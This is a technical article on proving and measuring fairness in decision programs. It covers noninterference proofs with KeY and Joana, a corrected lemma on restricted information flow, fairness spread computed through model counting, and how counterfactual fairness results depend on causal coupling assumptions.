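Teuber and Beckert report that KeY, a verification tool for Java programs, can prove that no one has a deviating counterfactual. KeY automates part of the logical proof, and the user helps construct the rest. The user writes the desired property into the code as an annotation. In a talk about the method, Teuber and Beckert used the line "determines \result \by score", which means that the score alone determines the result.

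The proof holds for every threshold T, so a company could let a machine learning system choose T without repeating the proof. It also covers changing gender and race at the same time. But it depends on the assumed range of 1 to 5. For a college rank of 5 and an experience of 17, the final score is 374 for applicants of gender 0 and 14 for everyone else. In the last branch of the table, the score is no longer negative after the subtraction, so the code does not add the 360 back. With a threshold of 100, the function would hire or reject such an applicant according to gender.

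The proof also leaves out what determines an applicant's college rank and experience. If gender affects how much experience people can gain, an applicant may have a deviating counterfactual even though the function satisfies noninterference. To rule that out, an analyst would have to add a causal model that produces the function's inputs and prove noninterference for the model and function combined.

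### Religion in the German wage-tax program

German employers have to deduct wage tax from salaries before paying them. The government publishes a Java program for the calculation, along with 26 pages of flow charts. The program has about 1,500 lines and 26 methods, which share and reuse many variables. It takes 35 inputs and produces 17 outputs. The inputs include the employee's religious affiliation because one of the outputs is church tax.

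Teuber and Beckert wanted to know whether religion could also affect the wage tax, for instance because of a programming error. They could not test every combination of inputs, because 21 of the inputs can be arbitrary integers. Instead, they used Joana, an automatic tool that Snelting, Giffhorn and colleagues describe in detail in *Checking Probabilistic Noninterference Using JOANA*. Joana builds a graph of the program in which each node is a statement or an expression. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first supplies a value that the second uses, or if the first determines whether the second runs. If no path leads from a secret input to a public output, no information can flow between them in any run. For programs without parallel threads, a computer has checked the proof of this guarantee.

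Teuber and Beckert analysed the versions for 2015 to 2023 with Joana, which found no flow from religion to wage tax in any of them. The analysis needed no human help. According to Snelting and colleagues, Joana can handle programs of about 100,000 lines.

A path in the graph, however, shows only that information might flow. In the hiring function, gender decides whether the code subtracts 360 from the score, and the score decides the result. This creates a path from gender to the result, so Joana would raise a false alarm where KeY can prove there is no influence. Cruder methods raise even more false alarms. Barthe and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that checks based on data types reject a program that writes a secret to its output and immediately overwrites that output with 0.

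The wage-tax result means that two employees whose data are identical except for religion owe the same wage tax. The average wage tax may still differ between religions, because wages and family circumstances may differ. The result also does not establish counterfactual fairness, because the analysis included no model of how religion might affect a person's wages. The narrower result is the relevant one for checking whether the code follows the tax rules, since wage tax is supposed to depend on wages. But Teuber and Beckert warn that engineers may be tempted to use such a proof as a "seal" for their software, and recommend publishing every proof with its assumptions.

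### The mistake about justified exceptions

Strict noninterference forbids even uses of g that many people would accept. Beckert and colleagues give the example of a lender that wants to know whether a borrower will repay a loan before retiring. They suggest letting the program use the borrower's age only to check whether that age plus the loan's duration is at most the retirement age.

Teuber and Beckert generalised this idea with a function R(g, u) that sorts all possible inputs into classes. A program satisfies what they call restricted information flow if, for all g, g′ and u,

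R(g, u) = R(g′, u) implies P(g, u) = P(g′, u).

The program must then give two people with the same u the same decision if they are in the same class, but may treat them differently otherwise. The paper claimed in Lemma 2 that such a program guarantees conditional demographic parity when g and u are independent, meaning that within each class, every group would get a yes at the same rate.

Marco Favier showed that this is false. His counterexample has two equally common groups, A and B, and an independent input u that is true or false with equal probability. The program returns u for people in class 0 and the opposite of u for people in class 1.

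| Group | u | Class | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 0 | yes |
| A | false | 1 | yes |
| B | true | 1 | no |
| B | false | 0 | no |

The program accepts everyone in group A and rejects everyone in group B. It still satisfies restricted information flow, because people from A and B with the same u are never in the same class, so the definition never requires equal decisions. In both class 0 and class 1, all members of A are accepted and all members of B are rejected, which is as far from parity as possible.

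The faulty proof applied the argument for Lemma 1 inside each class. That argument works only if u has the same distribution in every group. u has the same distribution in A and B overall, but in class 0 it is true for everyone in A and false for everyone in B.

The lemma also fails for the paper's own loan program. The program's exceptional class is applicants aged 60 or over with a score of 6 or 7, and everyone else is in the ordinary class. In the ordinary class, younger applicants can have any score from 1 to 10, and five of those ten scores earn a loan. Older applicants can have any score except 6 or 7, and three of those eight scores earn a loan. If scores are spread evenly from 1 to 10, the loan rate in the ordinary class is 50% for younger applicants and 37.5% for older ones.

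If the classes depended on u alone, the distributions would be equal again. But then people with the same u would always be in the same class, so restricted information flow would allow no exceptions and would be the same as noninterference.

Teuber and Beckert added a correction to the extended version of their paper, credited Favier and withdrew three parts:

- the section on restricted information flow, including Lemma 2
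- an appendix on a related property, conditional information flow, which demands equal treatment only outside a stated exception
- a final example about salaries, in which an employer pays a fixed benefit to employees who are pregnant, disabled or recently out of hospital

Lemmas 1 and 4 still hold, and the numerical measures, the causal analysis and the tax and insurance case studies are unaffected. The proof for the hiring function is also unaffected, because it concerns noninterference without exceptions. KeY can still prove that a program satisfies restricted information flow, but Favier's program shows that this may guarantee little about the program's fairness. The version that Teuber and Beckert published in the conference proceedings in March 2024 still contains Lemma 2 and has no correction notice, so readers could easily miss the problem.

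### A proof system for classifiers that an auditor can only query

Joana and KeY need a program's code, and Lemma 4 also needs the equations of a causal model. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) deals with classifiers that an auditor can query but not inspect. Each basic statement in its system links a list of facts about a person, which may be incomplete, to the probability that the classifier gives a certain output. For example, a 27-year-old woman who is not white and is married or divorced gets a loan with probability 0.60.

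The first part covers individual fairness, which they define as giving the same output to people who differ only in the protected attribute. In the proof system, this becomes a rule about adding facts. The auditor may add "woman" to a list and keep the probability of 0.60 only if gender and the loan decision are independent given the facts already on the list. A causal graph, which records the direct causes of each variable, shows when this condition holds.

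Ceragioli and Primiero added the causal graph because data can look fair for each protected attribute separately but not for combinations of attributes. In their example, the rate of positive outcomes is 79% for both values of each of two protected attributes, but two of the four combinations have a rate of 90% and the other two a rate of 75%. Comparisons on one attribute miss this disparity because they leave out the other. A proof of noninterference avoids the problem if g includes all the protected attributes, as it did with gender and race in the hiring function.

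For counterfactual fairness, Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, compare two queries.

1. The auditor enters all the known facts about a person and notes the probability p of a positive decision.
2. The auditor changes the protected attribute, deletes every fact that it influences directly or indirectly, and notes the new probability q.
3. A set of rules checks that the second list really is the counterfactual version of the first. The auditor may erase the new value of the protected attribute, any fact that this attribute does not influence, and any causal link that does not lead into it. The list is correct if the auditor can erase everything on it.
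4. The classifier passes if p and q are equal or, in a looser version, if they differ by less than a chosen threshold.

In their example, the protected attribute is marital status, and the person is a married man with a PhD, an admission test score of 1100, an income of 65,000 and five years of experience. The classifier gives him a loan with probability 0.60. Marital status influences income and experience in the assumed graph, so the second list omits them and includes only that he is a divorced man with a PhD and a test score of 1100. The probability is again 0.60, so the classifier passes for this person.

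In this test, the combined program recomputes the effects of the protected attribute from the person's background, whereas in Lemma 4 Ceragioli and Primiero delete them. They delete these facts because an auditor cannot add inputs to an existing classifier, and the available inputs may not be enough to compute what the facts would have been. Their method therefore needs only the causal graph, not equations. But the deleted facts are also evidence about the person's background, and the second query loses that evidence.

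The two-input program adds no surcharge in either group for the driver in group 1 with an engine power of 7, as Lemma 4 confirms. In Ceragioli and Primiero's test, the first query gives a surcharge probability of 0. The second query can include only the fact that the driver is in group 0, because gender influences engine power. If the classifier answers with the average for group 0, the probability q is 0.4, since 40% of those drivers have an aggressiveness above 0.6. This q describes an average member of group 0 rather than this driver, so the program fails the test although nobody has a deviating counterfactual.

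A program can also pass when it should fail. If a program returns g XOR c, where c is a hidden coin toss, the probability of a yes is one half in both queries, but changing g while keeping c fixed would flip every individual decision. Lemma 4 does not apply to P while the toss is hidden, but writing c into b and checking the combined program for noninterference would reveal the flips.

The two methods also differ in scope. A proof of noninterference for the combined program covers all people and all groups, while each comparison of p and q covers one list of facts and one change. When the protected attribute influences none of the classifier's other inputs, there is nothing to recompute or delete, and both methods reduce to the flip test.

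## How is the share of people with a deviating counterfactual computed from code?

When a program fails noninterference, a verification tool can report two inputs that differ only in group but get different decisions. This pair does not show how common such cases are. If the program has finitely many equally likely inputs, an analyst can find the share by counting the inputs for which changing the group would change the decision. Teuber and Beckert derive this count from a measure used in computer security, so they can compute it with existing software.

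### Guessing the group from the decision

Security engineers accept that a password checker reveals something about the password, so they measure how much. One common measure is the probability that an attacker guesses the secret in one try. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) calls this Bayes vulnerability. Conditional vulnerability, written V, is the same probability for an attacker who sees the public inputs and the program's output.

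Suppose the correct password is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and a user types one of these numbers at random. One time in three, the checker accepts the number, and the attacker knows the password. Otherwise two candidates remain, and a guess is right half the time. The attacker's probability of guessing correctly is therefore V = 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Without the checker's result, it would be only 1/3.

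For fairness, the secret is the protected attribute g, and the observer sees u and the decision d. Write Pr(g, d, u) for the probability that a random person belongs to group g, has the inputs u and gets the decision d. Then

V = sum over all u and d of max over g of Pr(g, d, u).

The maximum appears because the observer always guesses the most likely group.

A good fairness measure should be higher for a less fair program, but V may not be when one group is large. In an example by Teuber and Beckert, 98% of people belong to group 1, everyone has the same u, and the program decides partly at random. The following two programs fit their example.

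| | Chance of a yes in group 1 | Chance of a yes in group 0 | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 97% | 97% | 0.98 |
| Program B | 97% | 0% | 0.98 |

Program B rejects the whole minority, but V is the same. After a yes, the observer guesses group 1. After a no from program B, group 1 is still the better guess, because its rejected members make up 0.98 × 0.03 = 2.94% of the population, while those of group 0 make up 2%. The observer guesses group 1 every time and is right 98% of the time, whatever the program does to group 0.

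Soares and colleagues define leakage as the difference between the vulnerability before and after the observer sees the output, which subtracts what the observer already knew. This does not solve the problem, because guessing group 1 is also right 98% of the time before any decision, so the leakage is zero for both programs.

If the program is deterministic and u is independent of g, V increases only slightly with unfairness, from 0.98 if the group never matters to 1 if it always matters. With two equally large groups, V would increase from 0.5 to 1.

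### Fairness spread

Teuber and Beckert's remedy is to compare the groups' chances directly. Let μ(g, u) be the chance of a yes for a person in group g with inputs u. The fairness spread is

S = sum over all u of Pr(u) × [ max over g of μ(g, u) − min over g of μ(g, u) ].

The bracket is the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated group at a given u, and S is the average of this gap over all people. The fairness spread is 0 for program A and 0.97 for program B.

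This formula does not include group sizes, so if u is independent of g and every group has members, S stays the same when one group grows and another shrinks (Lemma 3 in Teuber and Beckert's paper). Teuber and Beckert consider this property desirable because a biased credit program is unacceptable whether it discriminates against 10% of the population or 50%. Without independence, the property fails, since a change in group sizes could also change how common each u is.

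Their Theorem 1 connects S with V. Suppose there are n equally common groups and u is independent of g.

1. Each group has probability 1/n, so Pr(g, d, u) = 1/n × Pr(u) × Pr(d | g, u).
2. For a given u, the sum over the two decisions is therefore 1/n × Pr(u) × [ max μ(g, u) + max (1 − μ(g, u)) ], where the first maximum belongs to yes and the second to no.
3. The group with the highest chance of a no is the one with the lowest chance of a yes, so the second maximum equals 1 − min μ(g, u).
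4. The bracket is now 1 plus the gap between the groups. Adding up over all u gives n × V = 1 + S.

So S = n × V − 1. For the password checker, with three possible passwords and V = 2/3, this gives S = 1. That is correct because, whatever the user types, the answer could be yes or no depending on the secret.

The theorem assumes that all groups are the same size, but Lemma 3 makes it usable for real populations. An analyst can compute V under this assumption and convert the result to S, which does not depend on group sizes.

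### Counting the decisions that each input allows

For a deterministic program, μ(g, u) is always 0 or 1. The gap at u is then 1 if some group would get a yes and another a no, and 0 if all groups would get the same decision. S is the share of people with inputs u for which the decision depends on the group.

When all inputs u are equally likely, this share comes from a count. Let C be the number of pairs (u, d) for which at least one group gets decision d with inputs u. Lemma 7 gives V = C / (n × number of inputs u), and combining this with Theorem 1 gives

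S = C / (number of inputs u) − 1.

Each input adds 2 to C if changing the group can produce both decisions, and 1 if it can produce only one. Dividing C by the number of inputs and subtracting 1 gives the fraction of inputs for which both decisions are reachable.

Teuber and Beckert apply this to three loan programs. There are ten age groups, numbered 0 to 9 by decade, and the credit score is a whole number from 1 to 10. All scores are equally likely, and age does not influence them.

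- The group program approves everyone except members of group 0 and ignores the score.
- The score program approves everyone with a score of at least 8.
- The mixed program requires a score of 8 from groups 6 to 9 and a score of 6 from the others.

| Program | Scores that allow both decisions | C | V | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | all ten | 20 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Score | none | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mixed | 6 and 7 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.2 |

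The values of V are hard to interpret on their own. A blind guess among ten groups is right 10% of the time, and seeing a yes-or-no decision can at most double that chance. The group program therefore has a V of only 0.2, even though it decides by age alone.

Real credit scores are not spread evenly, so Teuber and Beckert put the decision program inside a larger one that turns evenly distributed inputs into the distribution they want. In their example, 30% of people have a score of 6 or 7, so the larger program takes a number from 1 to 100 and turns 30 of these numbers into a 6 or a 7. The mixed program's code is the same as before, but it now affects more people, so C is 130 and S = 130/100 − 1 = 0.3.

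Counting also requires a finite number of inputs, so an analyst has to round continuous quantities. Teuber and Beckert represented the engine-only insurance program's inputs in hundredths and obtained a fairness spread of 0.36, compared with 0.375 for continuous values. Rounding to hundredths should cause a difference of about this size.

### Fairness spread and the deviation probability

The loan example assumed that age has no influence on the score. If g does influence u, the analyst applies the same formulas to the combined program Q(g, b), with the background b in the place of u. Lemma 5 states that the deviation probability is then at most S:

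Pr[Diff(b) = 1] ≤ S.

For a person with background b, the difference function compares the person's actual decision with the decision in each other group, while fairness spread compares every pair of groups, including pairs without the person's own group. A maximum over more pairs cannot be smaller, so Diff(b) is at most the gap at b, and averaging over all people gives the lemma. With two groups there is only one pair, so the two numbers are equal.

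Teuber and Beckert claim equality only for two groups. For a deterministic program with yes-or-no decisions, however, equality holds for any number of groups, by a short argument that their paper does not contain:

1. Suppose the gap at b is 1. Then some group g₁ would get a yes and some group g₂ would get a no.
2. The person's actual decision is either a yes or a no.
3. If it is a yes, it differs from the decision in g₂. If it is a no, it differs from the decision in g₁. Either way, Diff(b) = 1.
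4. Suppose instead that the gap is 0. Then all groups get the same decision, and Diff(b) = 0.

Diff(b) therefore equals the gap for every b, so their averages are also equal. For the mixed loan program, 0.2 is the exact share of applicants with a deviating counterfactual.

Both conditions matter. If a program outputs scores, a person's score can lie between those of the best-treated and worst-treated groups. It is then closer to each of them than they are to each other, so the average of Diff(b) can be smaller than the average gap. If a program uses a random number that the analyst leaves out of b, S can be too low. For example, a program that returns g XOR c, where c is a coin toss, gives both groups a yes half the time, so S is 0 if b leaves out c. If b includes c, S is 1, because every decision depends on the group.

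If an auditor compares each person with only one randomly chosen other group, S is only an upper bound on the share of people for whom the test finds a different decision. In the mixed program, a fifth of applicants have a score of 6 or 7, with which six groups would get a loan and four would not. If the groups are equally common, a person's own group and a random other group get different decisions at these scores in 48 of 90 cases. The chance of finding a different decision is therefore 0.2 × 48/90, or about 0.107, so the test misses about half of the applicants with deviating counterfactuals. In the group program, S is 1, but the test finds a difference in only 18 of 90 cases, or 20%, and misses the other four fifths of applicants. This is because nine tenths of applicants would get a different decision only in group 0, and the test usually picks another group.

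S also includes both people who benefit from their group and people who lose by it. When the age groups are equally common, the mixed program refuses 8% of applicants a loan that they would get if they were younger, and grants 12% a loan that they would not get if they were older. Changing the proportion of older applicants changes this split but not the 20% total.

### A credit program with equal approval rates

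Fairness spread can be large even when approval rates don't differ between groups. In Teuber and Beckert's workshop paper, an example credit program favours small loans for one gender and large loans for the other. Applicants request an amount from 1 to 10. The program approves amounts up to a threshold T for gender 0 and amounts above 10 − T for the other gender.

Each gender can get a loan for exactly T of the ten amounts. If all amounts are equally common for both genders, the approval rate is T/10 for each, so the program satisfies demographic parity for every T.

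To find S, count the amounts for which the genders get different decisions. If T is at most 5, the two sets of approved amounts do not overlap, so the decisions differ for 2T amounts. If T is above 5, both genders get a yes for the amounts in the middle, and the decisions differ only for the 10 − T smallest and the 10 − T largest amounts. In both cases

S = 2 × min(T, 10 − T) / 10.

| T | Approval rate of each gender | Amounts with different decisions | S |
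|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | none | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 1, 2, 9, 10 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 50% | all ten | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 1, 2, 9, 10 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 100% | none | 0 |

Only at T = 0 and T = 10 does the program satisfy noninterference, because it then rejects everyone or accepts everyone.

The credit program is as unfair as its approval rates allow. In Fawkes and Evans's example with two groups, the deviation probability was at most twice the smaller of r and 1 − r, where r is the approval rate. The credit program has r = T/10 and reaches this maximum for every T. A program that approved amounts up to T for everyone would have the same approval rates but a fairness spread of 0. One can tell the two programs apart by analyzing their code, but not from records of how many men and women got credit.

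### How software counts inputs it cannot list

The loan programs have few enough inputs to check by hand, but a program that takes three 32-bit integers has 2⁹⁶ possible inputs, too many to try one by one. The tools therefore translate the program into a logical formula whose variables are the individual bits of the inputs, outputs and all intermediate results. Each assignment that makes the formula true represents one possible run of the program. Model counting means counting these assignments.

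For fairness spread, the count has to ignore g. In the mixed program, a score of 7 and a yes can occur together in six groups, which makes six different runs but only one pair in C. Projected model counting can count such pairs correctly. The analyst names the variables of interest, here u and d, and the tool counts each combination of their values once if at least one choice of the other variables makes the formula true. *Sound Probabilistic #SAT with Projection* (Klebanov, Weigl and Weisbarth, 2016) had already used an approximate form of projected counting to measure how much information programs leak.

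An exact counter such as Ganak returns the true number of solutions. Many exact counters first rewrite the formula into a form in which counting is easy, but the rewritten formula can be enormous. Model counting has been known since 1979 to be #P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly (*Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting*, 2025). Finding one solution is much easier in practice. Programs for that task routinely handle millions of variables, while counters manage far fewer (Naik, Garg and colleagues, *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, 2026).

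Approximate counters save time by counting a small random sample of the solutions. ApproxMC, first released in 2013, adds random conditions to the formula, such as that an odd number of certain bits must be 1. Each condition removes about half of the solutions. When few enough remain, the tool counts them and doubles the result once for every condition it added. It repeats this several times to make a bad estimate unlikely. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the estimate c then satisfies

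Pr[ true count / (1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε) × true count ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The usual settings are ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, which give the estimate at least an 80% probability of being between 56% and 180% of the true count.

Teuber and Beckert used counterSharp, a tool that Teuber and Weigl built in *Quantifying Software Reliability via Model-Counting* (2021) to count the inputs for which a C program fails. The user states in the code what should hold, and counterSharp adds instructions that record every violation. A second tool, cbmc, turns the result into a formula, and a counter of the user's choice counts the inputs that satisfy it. The formula reproduces the computer's arithmetic bit by bit, including overflow, where a number becomes too large for its storage space and wraps around to a negative value. A competing tool that ignored overflow reported that one test program worked for a third of its inputs,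 when it worked for two thirds.

In the tests by Teuber and Weigl, the largest program that counterSharp could handle had about 1,300 lines. With ApproxMC, the analysis took about 12 minutes on an ordinary four-core processor, and with Ganak it ran out of time. For a program of about 114,000 lines, the tools could not produce the formula within 15 minutes. Loops and large inputs also make programs harder to analyse. A formula has no loops, so cbmc has to write out every repetition, and programs with loops of 500 or more repetitions were often slow or impossible to analyse. The tools took only seconds to analyse a short program that adds up three integers, but failed when the program had five integers to add.

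Counters have improved since then. *CSB* (Shaw and Meel, 2026) combines ApproxMC and Ganak with a translator for formulas about fixed-size binary numbers, and it supports projected counting directly. It solved 640 of 661 test problems from areas such as cryptography and software verification, while an earlier approximate tool solved 111. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021-2023* (2025) also covered projected weighted counting, in which each solution has its own weight. An analyst could use the weights to represent an uneven distribution of credit scores without wrapping the decision program in a larger one. The same survey reports growing interest in certified counts, which come with evidence that a separate program can check. This evidence would help a regulator who has to rely on a count from the company under review.

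### Why a small share needs a direct count

An approximate counter can give a useless estimate of fairness spread if the analyst uses it to count the wrong quantity. Suppose a program has a million equally likely inputs u, and the decision depends on the group for 10,000 of them, so S is 0.01. Then C is 1,010,000. The counter's error is proportional to C, but S depends only on how far C exceeds one million. The analyst can instead count the 10,000 deviating inputs directly.

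| Number counted | True count | Estimated S with ε = 0.8 | Estimated S with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable decisions, C | 1,010,000 | −0.44 to 0.82 | 0 to 0.020 |
| Deviating inputs | 10,000 | 0.0056 to 0.018 | 0.0099 to 0.0101 |

With the usual tolerance, an estimate based on C cannot distinguish a nearly fair program from a very unfair one, and it may even be negative. Even with a tolerance of 1%, it cannot show whether anyone has a deviating counterfactual. A direct count gives the right order of magnitude even with the usual tolerance.

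Teuber and Weigl ran into the same problem with software failures. One of their programs fails for 2⁶⁴ of its 2⁹⁶ inputs, or about one in four billion. When they estimated the failure rate by subtracting the approximate number of successes from the approximate total, the possible results ranged from −2.23 to 0.69. In another case, ApproxMC found about 1.5 × 2⁹⁵ failing inputs among 2¹²⁷, yet it also returned 2¹²⁷ for the successful inputs. The number of failures was much smaller than the permitted error in the number of successes. Teuber and Weigl advise users to look at the counts as well as the ratios.

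To count deviating inputs directly, an analyst can join two copies of the program with the same u and separate groups, as in a proof by self-composition. The formula requires the first copy to return yes and the second to return no, and the counter projects the solutions onto u. Each input for which the group matters then counts once, however many pairs of groups disagree. If there are no such inputs, the true count and both limits in the counter's guarantee are 0. However, the formula contains the program twice. Lemma 7 needs only one copy, so it remains the simpler choice with an exact counter, where subtraction adds no error.

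Naik and colleagues count deviating cases directly in decision tree ensembles, a common type of machine learning model. An ensemble adds up the outputs of many small trees of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is below 20,000. The thresholds in these questions divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and the output is constant within each region. Naik and colleagues count the regions where changing only the protected features can change the output by more than a chosen margin. Their tool, XCount, splits this problem into parts, counts each one and combines the results in a way that accounts for overlaps. The final count has the same kind of guarantee as ApproxMC's.

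In tests on 3,194 problems based on ten datasets, XCount reportedly outperformed general exact and approximate counters by an order of magnitude. The tests used ensembles of 10 to 100 trees that were three to six questions deep.

The resulting count is not yet a deviation probability. XCount carries out the flip test, keeping all other features fixed, so it misses any influence of the protected attribute on those features. It also weights every region equally, so a region with a thousand applicants counts as much as one with none, such as a region for 19-year-olds with 30 years of work experience. To obtain the share of people affected, an analyst would have to weight each region by its share of the population.

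## How much do the numbers depend on the causal assumptions?

Recomputing the other features when counting deviating cases, rather than freezing them, requires a causal model, so the count depends on that model as well as on the program. Teuber and Beckert show how large this effect can be with two of their loan programs. The score program requires a credit score of 8 from everyone, while the mixed program requires an 8 from applicants aged 60 or over and a 6 from everyone else. When age has no influence on the score, the fairness spread, which here equals the share of people with a deviating counterfactual, is 0 for the score program and 0.2 for the mixed program. When age does influence the score, the score program has the larger spread.

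### A loan model in which age affects the score

The causal model, which is invented, has four equations:

- age group = b₁
- income = b₂
- zip code = b₃ if the age group is 6 or higher, and b₄ otherwise
- score = income + zip code

The zip code is a number that ranks neighbourhoods. Age group and income are whole numbers from 0 to 9, b₃ lies between −1 and 5, and b₄ lies between −3 and 3. All values are equally likely, and the four background variables are independent of one another. Older applicants (groups 6 to 9) therefore live in neighbourhoods that rank two points higher on average.

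The model and the programs distinguish only between older and younger applicants. So a person has a deviating counterfactual exactly when the decision they would get as an older applicant, with zip code b₃, differs from the one they would get as a younger applicant, with zip code b₄.

Under the score program, people with an income of 6 need a zip code of at least 2 to get a loan. Four of the seven possible values of b₃ are high enough, and two of the seven values of b₄ are. Of the 49 combinations, 4 × 5 = 20 give a loan only to the older version of the person and 3 × 2 = 6 give one only to the younger version, so the decisions differ in 26. The following table shows the same count for every income.

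| Income | Sufficient values of b₃, either program | Sufficient values of b₄, score program | Sufficient values of b₄, mixed program | Deviating combinations, score program | Deviating combinations, mixed program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 22 | 24 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 26 | 24 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 26 | 20 |
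| 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 22 | 12 |
| 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 131 | 112 |

There are 10 × 49 = 490 combinations, so the fairness spread is 131/490 = 0.267 for the score program and 112/490 = 0.229 for the mixed program. Teuber and Beckert's software computed 0.27 and 0.23 in less than two seconds.

They explain the reversal by saying that the mixed program partially counteracts the influence of age on the score. For approval rates, it counteracts that influence completely. Older applicants have zip codes two points higher but also need a score two points higher, so both age groups have the same chance of a loan at every income.

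### Where the 23% comes from

The mixed program has deviating counterfactuals despite these equal rates because the model draws b₃ and b₄ independently, so how good a person's neighbourhood is at one age is unrelated to how good it would have been at another. For example, a younger applicant with an income of 6 and a zip code of 3, the best neighbourhood in which younger people live, gets a loan. In the counterfactual where this person is older, the model draws a new zip code at random from −1 to 5, and three of the seven possible values are too low for a loan.

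An analyst could just as well have written the third equation with a single background variable, so that the zip code is b₄ for younger applicants and b₄ + 2 for older ones. Each age group would have the same distribution of zip codes as before, and the same approval rate at every income. But the mixed program would give an older applicant a loan if b₄ + 2 + income is at least 8, and a younger one if b₄ + income is at least 6. These conditions are identical, so nobody would have a deviating counterfactual, and the 23% would fall to 0% even though everything a lender could record would stay the same.

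The two versions of the model differ only in their coupling, which is the assumption about how a person's circumstances in one group relate to the circumstances the same person would have in another. Silva's correlation ρ between the scores a person would have in two groups also describes a coupling. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) restates counterfactual fairness in terms of couplings. If a person's group and features determine the background, the causal model pairs every set of features u in one group with a counterpart T(u) in the other. A program is then fair if P(g, u) = P(g′, T(u)) for every pair.

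De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, illustrates the problem with an invented drug trial. Average health is about 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6, and patients vary around both averages in the same way. Alice took a dose of 4 and has a health score of 5. Two different assumptions about how patients would fare at the other dose both fit the trial's results perfectly. If patients kept their rank at the higher dose, everyone would gain about 1.9 points and Alice would have scored 6.9. If the ranks reversed, so that the sickest patients at one dose were the healthiest at the other, Alice would have scored about 12.6 and the higher dose would have harmed roughly one patient in six.

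An analyst can choose a coupling without noticing. De Lara points out that equations of the form "effect of the cause plus an individual error" always preserve ranks, because each person keeps the same error whatever the cause. For one of their predictors of law school grades, Kusner and colleagues used such equations to model earlier grades and entrance exam scores as the sum of a race effect, a sex effect and an error, and then predicted from the errors. The prediction error was 0.918, slightly lower than the 0.929 of the predictor based on estimated knowledge. They acknowledge that the improvement comes from stronger assumptions. One of these is that a student who did better than the average for their race and sex would have beaten the average of any other group by the same amount, had they belonged to it.

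No experiment can test such an assumption or measure ρ. De Lara notes that even if researchers could assign race at random, they would still see each individual with only one race. Data on the two age groups can therefore contradict an assumption about the effect of age on zip codes, but not one about the coupling of b₃ and b₄.

Researchers disagree about whether to make such untestable assumptions. De Lara recounts that the statistician Philip Dawid called them "metaphysical" in 2000 and wanted to restrict causal analysis to questions that experiments can answer. An auditor who followed this advice would compare the approval rates of the two age groups and find no fault with the mixed program. Kusner and colleagues reply that equal rates can hide opposite effects on individuals, and that anyone who assumes otherwise is making "a counterfactual claim in disguise". De Lara accepts that the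 choice of coupling is arbitrary, but wants analysts to state it openly and separately from the testable parts of the model.

### The range of possible answers

Approval rates limit the results any coupling can produce, even though data cannot determine the coupling. Among people with the same income, let p be the share who would get a loan as older applicants, q the share who would get one as younger applicants, and r the share who would get one either way.

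1. A share of p − r would get a loan only as older applicants, and a share of q − r only as younger ones. The deviation probability is the sum, p + q − 2r.
2. r cannot be larger than p or q. The deviation probability is therefore at least p + q − 2 × min(p, q), which equals |p − q|.
3. r cannot be negative, and it cannot be smaller than p + q − 1, because the shares of people who would get a loan at either age cannot add up to more than 1. The deviation probability is therefore at most p + q and at most 2 − p − q.

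Together, these steps give

|p − q| ≤ deviation probability ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q).

For an income of 6 under the score program, p = 4/7 and q = 2/7, so the deviation probability lies between 2/7 and 6/7. The average lower and upper limits over all ten incomes are 13/70 = 0.186 and 25/70 = 0.357 for the score program. For the mixed program, they are 0 and 24/70 = 0.343.

The comonotonic coupling reaches the lower limits at every income at once. It preserves ranks, so the person with the best neighbourhood among the young would also have had the best among the old. In the loan model this means b₃ = b₄ + 2. The countermonotonic coupling reverses the ranks, so that b₃ = 2 − b₄, and reaches the upper limits at every income at once.

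| Coupling | Score program | Mixed program |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks preserved, b₃ = b₄ + 2 | 0.186 | 0 |
| Independent draws | 0.267 | 0.229 |
| Ranks reversed, b₃ = 2 − b₄ | 0.357 | 0.343 |
| Same zip code where possible | 0.186 | 0.286 |

The last row describes people who would have lived in the same place at any age, as far as the distributions allow. Zip codes from −1 to 3 occur in both age groups, so people with these codes keep them. Only younger people live in the two worst neighbourhoods, −3 and −2, and they would have lived in neighbourhoods 4 and 5 if they had been older.

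Under this coupling, the mixed program is less fair than the score program. Five sevenths of people have the same score at any age. The score program always gives them the same decision, but the mixed program refuses them a loan in old age if their score is 6 or 7. Teuber and Beckert's finding that the mixed program is fairer therefore depends on the coupling. An analyst who assumes that people stay in their neighbourhoods would reach the opposite conclusion from the same records.

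Reversed ranks may seem far-fetched for neighbourhoods, and an analyst may have good reasons to exclude them, but those reasons would have to come from knowledge of how people choose where to live. With De Lara's method, the analyst can try intermediate cases by choosing a correlation between −1 and 1 for a pair of normally distributed variables. The method converts this correlation into a coupling that leaves both groups' distributions unchanged.

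Information about people also narrows the range. If we knew only that the score program approves 40% of older and 21% of younger applicants, and not their incomes, the upper limit would be 0.614 instead of 0.357. For the mixed program, which approves 40% of both groups, it would be 0.8 instead of 0.343. Income helps because people with an income of 2 never get a loan and so cannot have a deviating counterfactual. According to *Causality in the Can* (2024), a paper on whether diet drinks make people fat, additional variables can be used in this way only if the cause under study does not influence them. In the loan model, income meets this condition, but zip code does not, because age influences it.

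### Probabilities of causation

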